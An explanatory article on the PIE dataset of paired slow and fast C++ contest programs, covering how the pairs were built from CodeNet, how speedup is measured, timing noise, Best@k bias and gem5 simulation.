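# The PIE dataset: training language models on human performance edits scored by gem5 simulation

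## Background: slow and fast solutions, and how speedup is counted

PIE (Performance-Improving Edits) is a dataset of paired computer programs. The same person wrote both programs in a pair to solve the same problem, and the later one runs faster. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) presented the dataset as a way to train and test large language models on speeding up existing C++ code. The first release, in February 2023, used running times from real machines. The second, later that year, used times from gem5, a processor simulator, and has more than 77,000 training pairs. The best model in the paper made its test programs 6.86 times faster on average when given eight attempts at each. How to interpret that figure depends on where the programs come from, what a compiler would have improved anyway, and how the average is calculated.

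### Contests, judges and CodeNet

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs that solve precisely stated problems. The best-known contest for university students, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), goes back to 1970. Each team has five hours for 8 to 13 algorithmic problems, and the team that solves the most wins (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications*). An automatic system called an online judge compiles the submitted code and runs it on a prepared set of inputs. For each input, it checks that the program finished without an error, stayed within the time and memory limits, and printed output that satisfies the problem's rules. An input together with its expected output is called a unit test.

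Under ICPC rules, a program is accepted only if it passes every test within the time limit, and running faster than that earns no extra credit. The archives of online judges therefore contain many correct but slow programs, often followed by a faster attempt from the same person.

Acceptance is good evidence that a program is correct, but not proof, because a judge tests it only on the inputs it has. Wasik and colleagues cite work by Michal Forišek, who found ICPC and olympiad problems on which generally incorrect algorithms still score very well. This is a particular worry for a dataset about speed, since one way to make a program faster is to drop work that the tests don't require.

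PIE takes its programs from *CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021), IBM's collection of 13,916,868 submissions to 4,053 problems from two online judges, AIZU and AtCoder. C++ accounts for 8,008,527 of the submissions, and the judges accepted 4,353,049 of the C++ ones. Each record includes an anonymous user number, the time of submission, the verdict and the processor time used. Shypula and colleagues used the user numbers and submission times to put each programmer's accepted solutions to a problem in order, and they call this sequence a trajectory. They paired each solution in a trajectory with every later one and kept the pairs in which the later program cut the running time by more than 10%.

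CodeNet also limits what PIE can show. Its problems are mostly teaching exercises at high-school and early college level, each submission is a single file, and most contain only one function. Puri and colleagues advise against using CodeNet for anyone who wants business software with its programming interfaces and design patterns. Learning to speed up such programs teaches a model something about algorithms and input handling, but rather little about large systems.

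CodeNet has an average of only four test cases per problem, so Shypula and colleagues added cases that the developers of AlphaCode, a DeepMind project on solving contest problems, had generated with a language model. The median problem in PIE's test set has 104 test cases. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test case for its problem.

### What the compiler leaves to the programmer

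A compiler translates C++ into machine instructions and can improve the program on the way. Shypula and colleagues used version 9.3.0 of GCC, a very widely used free compiler, at the setting -O3. According to the GCC manual, the default setting, -O0, disables most optimizations. The setting -O1 reduces code size and running time without adding much compilation time, and -O2 adds nearly every optimization that doesn't trade space for speed. At -O3, the compiler also copies more functions into the places that call them, swaps the order of nested loops, and uses instructions that process several numbers at once. Both programs in a PIE pair are compiled at -O3, so any speedup comes on top of these optimizations.

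Compilers still leave a good deal of room for improvement, and Ghena (2025) gives the main reasons in *Compiler Optimizations*, a university lecture. An optimization must preserve the program's behaviour exactly, even in odd cases that the programmer doesn't care about. Compilers often analyse one function at a time, and they generally cannot improve a program's complexity, meaning how its running time grows with the size of the input.

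One of Ghena's examples is a loop that converts a text to lower case and, at every step, calls a library function to find the text's length. That function scans the whole text, so the total work grows with the square of the length. A programmer can see that the length never changes and move the call out of the loop. The compiler usually can't make this change, because it must assume that a function call could do anything. In another example, a loop keeps running past the last element it needs to change. With compiler optimization on, Ghena measured about 2.66 billion processor cycles for this loop and 0.13 billion for a version rewritten by hand to stop early, a factor of about 21.

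The same obstacle keeps the compiler from fixing a poor choice of library. A C++ program can read its input through the language's standard stream, `cin`, or through the older C function `scanf`, which is often faster. The compiler treats these as calls to different library code and keeps the one the programmer wrote. The programmer must also choose the algorithm, according to UT Austin's course slides *Optimization I*, and a better algorithm often matters more than any constant factor.

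Shypula and colleagues open with a very small case. The program reads a number N and prints the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to N. The slow version adds them up in a loop, so N = 1,000,000 takes a million additions. The fast version prints

N(N + 1) / 2,

which takes one addition, one multiplication and one division whatever the size of N. In the usual notation the loop is O(N), with time proportional to N, and the formula is O(1), with constant time.

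This example is an imperfect illustration of what compilers cannot do, though, because one major compiler does this. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, tried an almost identical loop. GCC kept the loop and, at -O3, ran parts of it in parallel. Clang, the other big open-source C++ compiler, replaced the loop with a closed formula.

*How LLVM optimizes power sums* (2019) sets out the method (LLVM is the compiler framework underneath Clang). LLVM represents each variable in a loop by its starting value and by what the loop adds to it on each pass. In the example, the total starts at 0, the first number added is 1, and the number added grows by 1 each time. Call these three values a, b and c. After n passes the total is

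a + b·n + c·n(n − 1)/2,

and with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 this comes to n + n(n − 1)/2, which is n(n + 1)/2. The compiler inserts the formula, the loop no longer serves any purpose, and a later step deletes it. GCC performs a similar analysis but by design leaves the loop alone if the formula looks expensive to compute, on the theory that whoever wrote the loop probably knew that it would run only a few times. So PIE's opening example is a real improvement under GCC, the compiler PIE uses, and would probably be worth little under Clang.

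A speedup depends on the test inputs as well as the two programs and the compiler. At N = 10, the two programs take almost the same time, most of it spent starting up and printing, but at N = 1,000,000,000 the loop is far slower.

### Two ways to teach a model the task

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each PIE example gives the model a slow program and trains it to produce the fast one.

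In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples before the new case in the prompt (the text the model receives), without changing the model's weights. In the basic version that Shypula and colleagues tried, the prompt contains two slow-fast pairs picked at random from the training set, followed by the program to speed up.

Before PIE, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) had reported that few-shot prompting needs much less data for each task, but that its results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models.

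### The four measures

PIE's test set has 978 slow programs. A model writes a new version of each, and Shypula and colleagues compute the following.

*Speedup* is the old running time divided by the new one. If a program took 3 seconds and now takes 1.5, its speedup is 2.0×. A new version that fails any test, or that runs slower than the original, counts as a speedup of 1.0×. The reported figure is the arithmetic mean over all 978 programs.

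*Percent optimized* is the share of the 978 test programs for which the new version is correct and at least 10% faster, which in practice means a speedup of 1.1× or more. This threshold is slightly lower than the one for including a pair in the dataset. A 1.1× speedup cuts running time by about 9.1%, while the dataset's pairs needed a cut of more than 10%, or a speedup above about 1.11×.

*Percent correct* is the share of programs whose new version passes every test, regardless of its speed. Shypula and colleagues treat it as a secondary result.

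For *Best@k*, the model writes k versions of each program at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the versions differ, and the evaluation keeps the fastest one that passes all tests. The other three measures then apply to that version. For example, percent correct at Best@8 is the share of programs for which at least one of eight versions passes all tests.

The rule about 1.0 makes sense because someone whose new version is broken or slow can go back to the old one and lose nothing. But it also means that a broken program gets the same speedup score as an unchanged one. Suppose one model speeds up half of the programs tenfold and breaks the rest, while another speeds up the same half tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged. Both score a mean speedup of 5.5×, and only percent correct tells them apart. A model that copies its input scores 100% correct, 0% optimized and 1.0×. Going back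 to the old version also requires knowing that the new one is wrong, and Best@k requires running and timing every candidate, so both depend on a good set of tests. Contest problems come with one, but much ordinary software doesn't.

### What an average of ratios hides

The mean speedup needs some care, because it is an average of ratios and a ratio has no upper limit. Take ten programs that each run for one second. A model leaves nine of them as they were and makes the tenth 50 times faster. The mean speedup is

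(9 × 1 + 50) / 10 = 5.9×.

However, running all ten programs used to take 10 seconds and now takes 9.02, of which the nine unchanged programs take 9 and the fast one takes 0.02. The total time has fallen by 9.8%, so the set runs about 1.11 times faster. If all ten programs had become 5.9 times faster, the mean speedup would be the same, but the total time would be 1.7 seconds.

Two further cases make the difference plainer. All of the programs again start at one second.

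| What the model does | Mean speedup | Percent optimized | Total time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one program 50 times faster, leaves nine unchanged | 5.9× | 10% | 9.02 s |
| Makes one program 100 times faster, leaves nine unchanged | 10.9× | 10% | 9.01 s |
| Makes all ten programs twice as fast | 2.0× | 100% | 5.00 s |

Raising the speedup on a single program from 50× to 100× nearly doubles the mean speedup but saves only another hundredth of a second. The model that halves every running time saves by far the most time but has the lowest mean speedup. These figures assume that every program starts at exactly one second. If the one improved program had instead taken 100 seconds and the other nine one second each, a 50× speedup would cut the total from 109 seconds to 11, and the mean of 5.9× would understate the benefit.

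Contest programs can have very large speedups, because replacing a loop with a formula can give almost any ratio if the test input is big enough. Percent optimized shows whether a high mean speedup comes from many programs or from a few. Neither figure gives the total time saved, since calculating that requires the running times.

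## The first release, February 2023: edits timed on real machines

Chen, Tarlow and colleagues had tried to learn from slow and fast contest solutions before PIE. Their 2022 paper, *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency*, studied Python solutions from Google Code Jam, an international programming contest. Tens of thousands of people had answered about 180 questions. Fast solutions were uncommon, and one at the 90th percentile ran more than twice as fast as the median. Chen and colleagues wanted a model that could give the author of an ordinary solution a hint about how to speed it up.

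Chen and colleagues paired solutions written by different people, who rarely choose the same names. They therefore began by replacing every variable name, function name and piece of quoted text with a generic placeholder. They then scored how similar two solutions were by the runs of eight consecutive tokens the solutions shared (a token is a small piece of program text, such as a name or a symbol). They included a pair if the two programs were similar and one ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the other. This gave 806,041 training pairs.

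The model learned 64 types of edit from these pairs. In training, it turned the slow and fast programs into lists of numbers, took the difference between them, and replaced that difference with the nearest of 64 stored ones. Given a new slow program, it could write 64 altered versions, one for each type. Some of the types matched changes programmers would recognise, such as adding a heap (a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest item) or turning one kind of loop into another.

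The placeholders made the edited programs impossible to run. In some of the published examples, every variable is named v, and a line may read `v = v`. Chen and colleagues therefore scored the output by how closely its text resembled known faster solutions. On their correctness score, which runs from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.760, against 0.572 for a standard Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) trained on the same pairs. But a program can closely resemble a correct one and still be wrong. On a stricter score that required an exact match with a known faster program, the model averaged 0.059 and the Transformer 0.006. Chen and colleagues called the renaming the first problem to solve before anyone could automate such edits.

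Shypula and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing programs from the same person. Two of the team, Milad Hashemi and Parthasarathy Ranganathan of Google, had also worked on the 2022 project. Someone who resubmits a solution usually keeps the names and structure and rewrites only a part, so the two versions differ mostly by the edit itself. The team expected this to make the task easier to learn. It also left the programs as they were written, so they would still compile and run. But a person's second attempt is limited to what that person thought of, and the fastest known solution to a problem may work quite differently.

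### Choosing the pairs

The first release covered Python, C++ and Java. Shypula and colleagues compared each accepted solution only with the next one in its trajectory, not yet with every later one. Suppose someone submits three accepted solutions that take 100, 95 and 60 milliseconds. The step from 100 to 95 saves only 5%, too little to be included, while the step from 95 to 60 saves 37% and becomes a training pair. The first and third solutions are not compared, even though the saving between them is larger.

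Besides meeting the 10% threshold, a pair had to have fewer than 150 non-empty lines and differ in fewer than half of its lines. Some Python programs were faster only because the programmer had deleted an unused library import, and the team used Autoflake to remove these pairs. They also put all solutions to a problem in the same part of the data (training, validation or test), so that no test problem appeared in the training data.

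| Language | Training pairs | Average cut in running time | Average length of slower program | Average number of differing lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 88,000 | 48.6% | 52 lines | 21 |
| Python | 35,000 | 37.1% | 23 lines | 10 |
| Java | 3,600 | 30.8% | 52 lines | 15 |

The team trained and tested models only on Python and C++.

The files in the project's online repository were selected by looser criteria than the paper describes. According to the documentation by Shypula and colleagues, the files include every pair with a recorded saving of at least 1%, and also pairs whose first version ran out of time. For those pairs, the first version's recorded time is a placeholder such as 1,000,000, so some speedups computed from the raw files would be absurdly high. If the second version took 20 milliseconds, for example, the apparent speedup would be 50,000×.

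### Twenty-five runs and a t-test

Shypula and colleagues first ran 5 to 10 unit tests on a model's new version of a program and rejected the version if it failed any. This was a weaker check than in the second release, which had a median of 104 tests per problem. If the new version passed, they ran it and the old program 25 times each and checked whether the difference in average time was larger than chance would explain. The sample settings in the repository discard the first run, which is often slower because the computer has not yet loaded the program into fast memory.

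For the comparison they used Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two groups of measurements have different averages. It allows one group to vary more than the other. If the old program's times have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁ over n₁ runs, and the new program's have m₂, s₂ and n₂, the test computes

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

The numerator is the time saved, and the denominator is how much the difference between two such averages would typically vary by chance.

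Suppose the old program averages 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, and the new one averages 95 with a standard deviation of 5. With 25 runs each, the denominator of t is √(4 + 1), or about 2.24, so t is 5/2.24, also about 2.24. If the two programs were equally fast, t would exceed 1.69 only 5% of the time, so the new program counts as faster. If it had saved only 2 milliseconds, t would have been 0.89 and it would not have counted as faster.

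The test was one-sided, so only evidence that the new program was faster could lead to a success. Its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, has to be that the new program is no faster than the old one, and a result that would be rare under that assumption (p below 0.05) counts against it. A footnote in the paper mistakenly states the null hypothesis as the new program being faster, but the rule for counting successes makes sense only with the null hypothesis given here.

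A statistically significant difference can be small. The example above is a speedup of 1.05×, less than the 10% that the second release requires. The test also assumes that the runs are independent. If another job slows the machine during all 25 runs of the old program and ends before the new program runs, the test will show a very significant improvement that has nothing to do with the code.

### What Codex and CodeGen achieved

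Codex was OpenAI's model for writing code, a descendant of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Its weights were not public, so the team prompted it with examples from PIE. The team also fine-tuned the 2-billion and 16-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, an open family of code models. In the table, "greedy" means the model wrote one answer per program, taking the most likely token at every step. In the other rows, the model wrote 16 or 32 versions of each program and the team kept the fastest correct one.

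| Model and setting | Python programs improved | Python speedup | C++ programs improved | C++ speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, no examples, greedy | 14.6% | 1.69× | 2.1% | 2.32× |
| CodeGen-16B, not fine-tuned, one example, greedy | 2.2% | 1.55× | 0.2% | 1.13× |
| Codex, greedy | 14.3% | 2.70× | 2.0% | 2.26× |
| CodeGen-2B, greedy | 8.2% | 2.32× | 0.2% | 1.13× |
| CodeGen-16B, greedy | 7.9% | 2.46× | 0.9% | 1.17× |
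| Codex, 16 versions | 38.9% | 2.61× | 8.5% | 1.69× |
| CodeGen-2B, 16 versions | 23.2% | 2.36× | 5.5% | 1.21× |
| CodeGen-16B, 16 versions | 25.6% | 2.53× | 4.3% | 1.28× |
| Codex, 32 versions | 45.3% | 2.62× | 13.0% | 1.73× |
| CodeGen-2B, 32 versions | 27.7% | 2.34× | 8.5% | 1.24× |
| CodeGen-16B, 32 versions | 30.3% | 2.45× | 4.7% | 1.26× (printed as 15.26) |

The first release averages speedups over the improved programs only, while the second counts every failure as 1.0×, which lowers the average. Under the second release's method, Codex's best Python result would be roughly 1 + 0.453 × 1.62, or 1.73×, and its best C++ result 1 + 0.130 × 0.73, or 1.09×. The first release's 2.62× and the second's 6.86× are therefore not directly comparable, even apart from how the team measured the times.

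With one greedy answer per program, adding examples to the prompt raised Codex's average speedup on Python from 1.69× to 2.70×, but the share of programs it improved stayed at about 14%. In a separate Python experiment, adding more examples raised the share of programs improved, though examples with very large or very small time savings seemed to hurt.

Fine-tuning clearly helped CodeGen in Python, where the 16-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2% to 7.9% and the 2-billion-parameter model did about as well. The C++ evidence is much weaker. A score of 0.2% means two of the 1,000 test programs. With 32 versions, the larger model improved fewer C++ programs than the smaller one. The team noted that the larger model's error on the validation data was still falling when training ended, so it may have needed more training.

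C++ was harder than Python for every model. One likely reason is that GCC at -O3 had already made many of the easy improvements, while Python has no comparable optimizing compiler. The C++ programs were also more than twice as long, which leaves more room for mistakes.

One of the C++ programs that Codex successfully sped up computes the Collatz sequence, in which each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by 1. The program counts steps until a number repeats. The slow version first creates an array for two million numbers and fills it with zeros. Codex's version stores only the current number and a table of the numbers seen so far. Shypula and colleagues attribute the speedup to fewer memory accesses. Much of it probably comes from not having to zero the large array. Shrinking an array can also produce a false gain if the tests never need the full size.

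### The abstract and the C++ results

Shypula and colleagues' C++ results don't support the claim in their abstract that Codex and CodeGen each achieved speedups of more than 2.5× for over 25% of the programs in both C++ and Python. No model improved more than 13.0% of the C++ programs, and the largest average speedup was 2.32×, which Codex reached on only 2.1% of the programs.

In Python, three rows pass both 2.5× and 25%: Codex with 16 and 32 versions, and CodeGen-16B with 16. The speedup in those rows is an average, so the share of programs that individually passed 2.5× could be well below 25%.

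The only C++ speedup above 2.5× in the published table, 15.26× for CodeGen-16B with 32 versions, is almost certainly a misprint. The same row lists an average cut in running time of 1.26% among improved programs. CodeGen's other C++ rows have speedups between 1.13× and 1.28× and cuts between 11% and 17%, so the two numbers were very probably swapped.

The printed order is also arithmetically impossible. The model improved 4.7% of 1,000 programs, or 47. If those programs saved 1.26% of their runtime on average, their savings would total about 59 percentage points. The average speedup would be highest if one program accounted for all 59 points. That program would run about 2.5 times as fast, but the average over all 47 would be only 1.03×.

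The paper has a smaller inconsistency about Codex in Python. The text reports that 436 of 1,000 programs (43.6%) improved with 32 versions, but the table gives 45.3%. The difference hardly affects the conclusion that Codex could speed up a large minority of short Python programs if it had many attempts, and a much smaller share of C++ programs.

### Errors in the training times

The 25 runs and the t-test applied only to the models' output. The training pairs relied on weaker evidence, the processor times in CodeNet, which has a single time for each submission, in whole milliseconds. Puri and colleagues collected these times from the two online judges, copying AtCoder's from its web pages.

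Whole milliseconds are too coarse for timing programs that run for only a few milliseconds. If one program takes 8.51 milliseconds and the next takes 8.49, and the judge rounds to the nearest millisecond, the recorded times will be 9 and 8. That looks like a saving of 11%, enough to pass the threshold, when the real saving is about 0.2%.

Shypula and colleagues documented the format of their data with a pair of Python programs for an AtCoder problem. The first repeatedly subtracts K − 1 from a number and counts the steps, and the second gets the same count from a single division. CodeNet lists their times as 28 and 17 milliseconds, a saving of 39%. When the team measured the two programs again, they took 45.4 and 45.9 milliseconds. The second was about 1% slower, so the two were practically equal, and rounding can't explain the discrepancy with CodeNet's times.

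The edit is sound, since one division replaces a loop that could run many times. The test inputs were probably so small that the loop didn't matter and both programs spent most of their time starting Python. A model could still learn something useful from this pair, but the recorded 39% doesn't measure the benefit of the edit and would mislead anyone who used it to rank or select edits.

Shypula and colleagues also found the same C++ program, a piece of template code, submitted more than once to one AtCoder problem. CodeNet's times for two of the submissions differed by a factor of 2.44, even though the judging environment was identical. That is a 59% reduction in run time, larger than the average reduction of 48.6% among the C++ training pairs.

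Two cases are too few to show how common such errors are, but the team's selection method would tend to collect them. A pair enters the dataset only if the second time is lower, so timing errors that make the second program look faster are more likely to be kept. Suppose two versions are equally fast and each recorded time has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10%. The apparent saving then has a standard deviation of about 14% and exceeds 10% in roughly 24% of cases. Under these assumptions, about a quarter of the edits that did nothing for speed would become training examples of speedups.

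### Timing identical programs

Careful measurement on one's own machine was also difficult. Shypula and colleagues took 500 pairs in which the "slow" and "fast" programs were identical and timed them with hyperfine, an open-source benchmarking tool. Every speedup should have been 1.0×, but the mean was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×.

The mean is above 1, even though neither program in a pair had any advantage, partly because speedup is a ratio. If a random slowdown doubles the first program's time in one pair and the second program's time in another, the errors cancel out when one adds up the times, but the two speedups are 2.0× and 0.5×, and their mean is 1.25×.

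The programs also run for a very short time. By default, hyperfine runs a command at least ten times and for at least three seconds in total, and checks for outliers. It normally starts each command through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and subtracts the shell's startup time. According to its documentation, this subtraction adds significant noise for commands that take less than 5 milliseconds, and the shell can be bypassed. This noise may account for some of the scatter. The rest could come from other work on the machine, which affects many runs in a row, so repeating the measurement a few more times would not remove it.

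### Why keeping the best of eight makes it worse

Measurement error can make a program look faster or slower than it is. Best@8 keeps the version with the fastest measured time out of eight, which is often one that looked faster because of error, so it tends to overstate the speedup. The size of this bias follows from the fact that the largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean.

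Now take a model that achieves nothing. It returns eight correct programs, all exactly as fast as the original, and each measured speedup has the mean and standard deviation from the test of identical pairs. The expected speedup of the version that the evaluation keeps is

1.12 + 1.42 × 0.36 ≈ 1.63×.

The apparent speedup would grow with the number of versions tried, from 1.32× with two to 1.49× with four and about 1.87× with 32, even though no program had become faster. A useless model would comfortably pass the 1.1× threshold on most programs.

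This calculation assumes that the eight errors are independent and normally distributed, and neither assumption is quite true. If the evaluation times the original program once and compares all eight versions with that measurement, the eight speedups share its error. Choosing the highest speedup then inflates the expected result only through the errors that aren't shared. If half of the variance in the speedup comes from timing the original, the expected result falls to about 1.48×.

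Real timing errors are also skewed, as are ratios of times. A busy machine can make a program take three times as long, but nothing can make it run in much less time than it needs. With the same mean and standard deviation, the expected best of eight is about 1.70× for a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed positive quantities. The exact figure depends on details that nobody has measured, but anything in this range would hide a real improvement of 10% or 20%. It would matter much less for a program that had really become ten times faster.

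The t-test gave the first release some protection against false successes, but its 5% false-success rate applies to only one comparison. If a model returned 32 unchanged versions of a program and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The real rate must have been far lower, since Codex with 32 versions improved only 13.0% of the C++ programs. Many versions would have failed the unit tests, and the comparisons were probably not independent. Still, some of Codex's rise from 2.0% with one greedy answer to 13.0% with 32 versions could be due to chance.

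A simple partial remedy is to pick the fastest version using one set of timings, then time it again for the score, so that lucky errors from the first round don't carry over. This would have made the models' scores more reliable, but tens of thousands of training pairs would still have had doubtful times. Shypula and colleagues instead stopped timing on real machines and relabelled the C++ programs with gem5.

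## The second release, late 2023: every program measured in gem5

gem5 is a program that imitates a computer. It runs another program instruction by instruction and works out how long each step would take on a processor and memory that the user has specified. According to gem5's project page, it combines two university simulators, m5 from Michigan and GEMS from Wisconsin, which merged in 2011, and its industrial users include ARM, AMD, Google and Samsung. Computer architects use it mainly to try out designs without building them. Shypula and colleagues used it as a stopwatch that gives the same reading every time.

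### From instructions to seconds

gem5 takes a compiled program that a real processor could also run and carries out its instructions faithfully, so the program prints real output, which the tests can check. gem5 also tracks how much time would have passed on the simulated machine.

Bruce (2023) explains in *The gem5 architecture simulator* that gem5 keeps time with a queue of events, each with the time at which it is due. If the queue holds events due at 10, 11, 20, 50, 52 and 55, gem5 carries out the event at 10 first. This creates a new event due at 51, which gem5 places between 50 and 52 before moving on to the event at 11. Nothing happens between events, so the simulated clock then jumps from 11 to 20. Time is measured in ticks, each usually one picosecond, or a trillionth of a second.

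Bruce follows one instruction through this queue. The processor first requests the instruction from its cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor that holds recently used data. The cache doesn't have it, so after a short delay it passes the request to main memory, where the request waits to be handled. Main memory then sends the data back through the cache to the processor. The processor decodes the instruction, executes it one cycle later and requests the next one. Each step is an event that schedules the next after a delay, and the delays add up to the running time.

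A real processor overlaps instructions in a pipeline, fetching one while it decodes a second and executes a third. Many processors can also start several instructions in the same cycle, and carry on with later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. gem5 offers processor models at several levels of detail. The simplest completes one instruction per cycle, and the most detailed executes instructions out of order, as a modern desktop or server chip does.

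Shypula's team simulated Intel's Skylake, a processor design first sold in 2015, using a set of gem5 settings named Verbatim. The notes for gem5's Skylake settings, *configuration details*, describe three versions, none of them called Verbatim. Verbatim is probably the version that follows the available documentation for the chip without further adjustment. That version can start up to four instructions per cycle and has a 13-stage pipeline.

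According to the same notes, the simulated chip has three levels of cache. The first holds 32 KiB of data. The second holds 1 MiB and takes 12 cycles to search, and the third holds 19.5 MiB and takes 44. Data that isn't in any of them has to come from main memory. With caches of these sizes, changing a data structure can change the simulated time even when the number of instructions stays the same. An array of two million four-byte integers takes 8 MB and fits only in the third cache, while one of 200,000 fits in the second.

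Lowe-Power, in *Understanding gem5 statistics and output*, prints the results of a very small run on a much simpler simulated machine with a clock of 1 GHz, or a billion cycles per second. The program executed 6,225 instructions in 57,467 cycles. The running time is the number of cycles divided by the clock frequency:

57,467 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000057 seconds.

The program used about nine cycles per instruction, partly because of memory. It accessed data 2,074 times, and 133 times the data weren't in the cache. These misses averaged about 108 cycles each, or roughly 14,300 in all. If the processor waited for every miss, they took up a quarter of the run. Lowe-Power also reports a run with exactly the same number of instructions that took 490,394 cycles, more than eight times as many. This was probably the same program on a machine without caches.

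In PIE, the slow and fast programs run on the same simulated processor at the same clock frequency, so the speedup is the ratio of their cycle counts.

gem5 can simulate a whole computer that boots Linux, or only the application, in which case gem5 itself stands in for the operating system. Shypula's paper calls gem5 a full-system simulator but doesn't state which of these modes the team used. The choice could matter for edits to input and output. A program that reads its input has to ask the operating system for it, and in application-only mode the operating system's own work may take little or no simulated time. The work of turning text into numbers happens inside the program and counts in both modes.

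### Why repeated runs agree

Bruce distinguishes the time gem5 predicts for the simulated program from the time gem5 itself takes to run on the host, the real computer. Another job on the host can slow gem5 down, but it does not change the events in gem5's queue or their delays. Two runs with the same starting state, program and input therefore end on the same tick. The simulated computer also has no unrelated jobs competing for its processor and no temperature that affects its clock.

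gem5 does have a mode without this guarantee. On its users' mailing list, a user described running the same experiment twice and getting completely different figures. The user had let the host's own processor run the first part of the work, through a Linux feature called KVM, and had then switched to a detailed simulated processor for the measured part. Jason (2024) replied that runs with KVM aren't deterministic, partly because KVM cannot stop after an exact number of instructions. The detailed simulation can then begin at a slightly different point each time. Jason recommended simulating the first part too, or saving the machine's state once and starting every run from there.

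This problem doesn't seem to affect PIE, since Shypula and colleagues describe their results as deterministic for every program that finishes. Two identical programs get a speedup of exactly 1.0×, whereas timing identical programs with hyperfine had given 1.12× on average. Lucky timing also no longer raises the score when the fastest of eight versions is chosen, so if none improves on the original, the best score is still 1.0×.

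However, an error in the simulator's model of the processor would also repeat in every run, so agreement between runs is not evidence that the times match a real Skylake chip.

### Building the pairs

The second release covers only C++. Simulating Python would have meant simulating its interpreter as well, at much greater cost.

The team again started from the trajectories in CodeNet, but compiled the programs with GCC at -O3 and ran them in gem5 on each problem's tests. It used the simulated times instead of the judges' recorded times and kept the 10% threshold.

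The first release compared only neighbouring solutions. In the earlier example of solutions that take 100, 95 and 60 milliseconds, the second release also compares the first with the third, a 40% reduction in running time, so it keeps two pairs instead of one. This lets a model learn from the full improvement between someone's first attempt and their best one, even if they made it in small steps.

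Comparing all solutions also gives more weight to people who resubmit often. A trajectory of n solutions has n − 1 neighbouring pairs but n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all. Someone with three solutions can contribute at most three pairs, while someone with ten can contribute up to 45, and many of those pairs share the same fast program.

The description of the second release doesn't include the first release's limits on program length and on the share of differing lines, so a pair can be a complete rewrite. In one training pair from Shypula's paper, both programs count the runs of identical letters in a text. The slow program reads letters through `cin`, puts a letter on a stack whenever it differs from the one on top, and prints the size of the stack. The fast program reads letters with the C function `getchar` and adds 1 to a counter whenever a letter differs from the one before it. The total speedup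 doesn't show how much came from faster reading and how much from dropping the stack.

Although the second release compared more pairs and didn't limit edit size, it has fewer C++ training pairs than the first, 77,967 against about 88,000. The team gives no breakdown of the difference. Some of the earlier pairs were probably dropped because their apparent time savings came from timing errors and were below 10% in gem5. Others may have belonged to problems without suitable tests.

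The relabelling took more than 42.8 million simulations. If each simulation ran one program on one test, and each program had about 80 tests, that would cover roughly half a million programs.

### Splits and tests

The team again put all programs for a given problem in the same split, but the data a model was trained on before PIE may have included solutions to the test problems.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
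|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 77,967 | 2,544 | 978 |
| Problems | 1,474 | 77 | 41 |
| Average pairs per problem | 53 | 33 | 24 |
| Median tests per problem | 82.5 | 75 | 104 |
| Median length of slow program, in tokens | 417 | 180 | 362 |
| Median length of fast program, in tokens | 372 | 110 | 319 |

The faster programs tend to be slightly shorter. In the training set, their median length is 11% below that of the slow programs. Some very long programs raise the training averages well above the medians, to 675 tokens for slow programs and 616 for fast ones. The slow programs in the test set average only 428 tokens, so the test set has fewer of these long programs.

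Most of the tests are AlphaCode's generated tests, which make it harder for a wrong program to pass. But small tests, however many there are, can't replace large ones for measuring speed, because a slow algorithm may still run quickly on small inputs.

A program with around a hundred tests has around a hundred running times, which the evaluation has to combine into one. Shypula and colleagues list the tests for each pair in their data files, but their documentation doesn't say how to combine the times. Two other sources suggest that PIE combines each program's times first and then divides one total by the other. *pie gem5 pairs*, a dataset that a third party built on PIE, includes a single aggregate running time for each slow program and each fast one. In a note on the project's GitHub page, Shypula proposed choosing a few tests that could predict "the full execution time" (AlexShypula, in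 *Improving the Speed of Evaluation*).

Averaging the speedups of individual tests would give a different result. If an edit leaves a small test at 1 millisecond and cuts a large one from 99 milliseconds to 9, the total falls from 100 milliseconds to 10, a speedup of 10×. The individual speedups are 1× and 11×, which average 6×. Using the average time per test instead of the total gives the same 10×, because both programs run the same number of tests. Whether total or average time is used, the slowest tests largely determine the result.

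### The two-minute limit

Simulation is slow. Bruce estimates that each simulated second takes well over 100,000 seconds of host time. Simpler models are faster, and at the speed of Lowe-Power's small run, one simulated second would take a little over seven minutes.

Shypula's team limited each test to two minutes of host time. That allows about 1.2 milliseconds of simulated time at Bruce's rate and about 0.28 seconds at Lowe-Power's rate. The detailed Skylake model is probably much closer to the lower figure. Contest judges often allow a program about two seconds, which would take more than two days to simulate at Bruce's rate.

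The team removed a small set of tests that would often have exceeded the limit. Given how the limit works, these may well have included the large inputs on which better algorithms gain most, but the team didn't measure the effect of removing them.

A slow program might compare every item in a list with every other, taking n² steps for n items, while a fast one might sort the list first and take about n log₂ n. This example assumes one step per cycle at 3 GHz and Bruce's rate of simulation.

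| Items in the list | Slow program | Fast program | Ratio | Host time for the slow program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 steps | about 10,000 steps | 100 | 33 seconds |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 steps | about 133,000 steps | 753 | 56 minutes |

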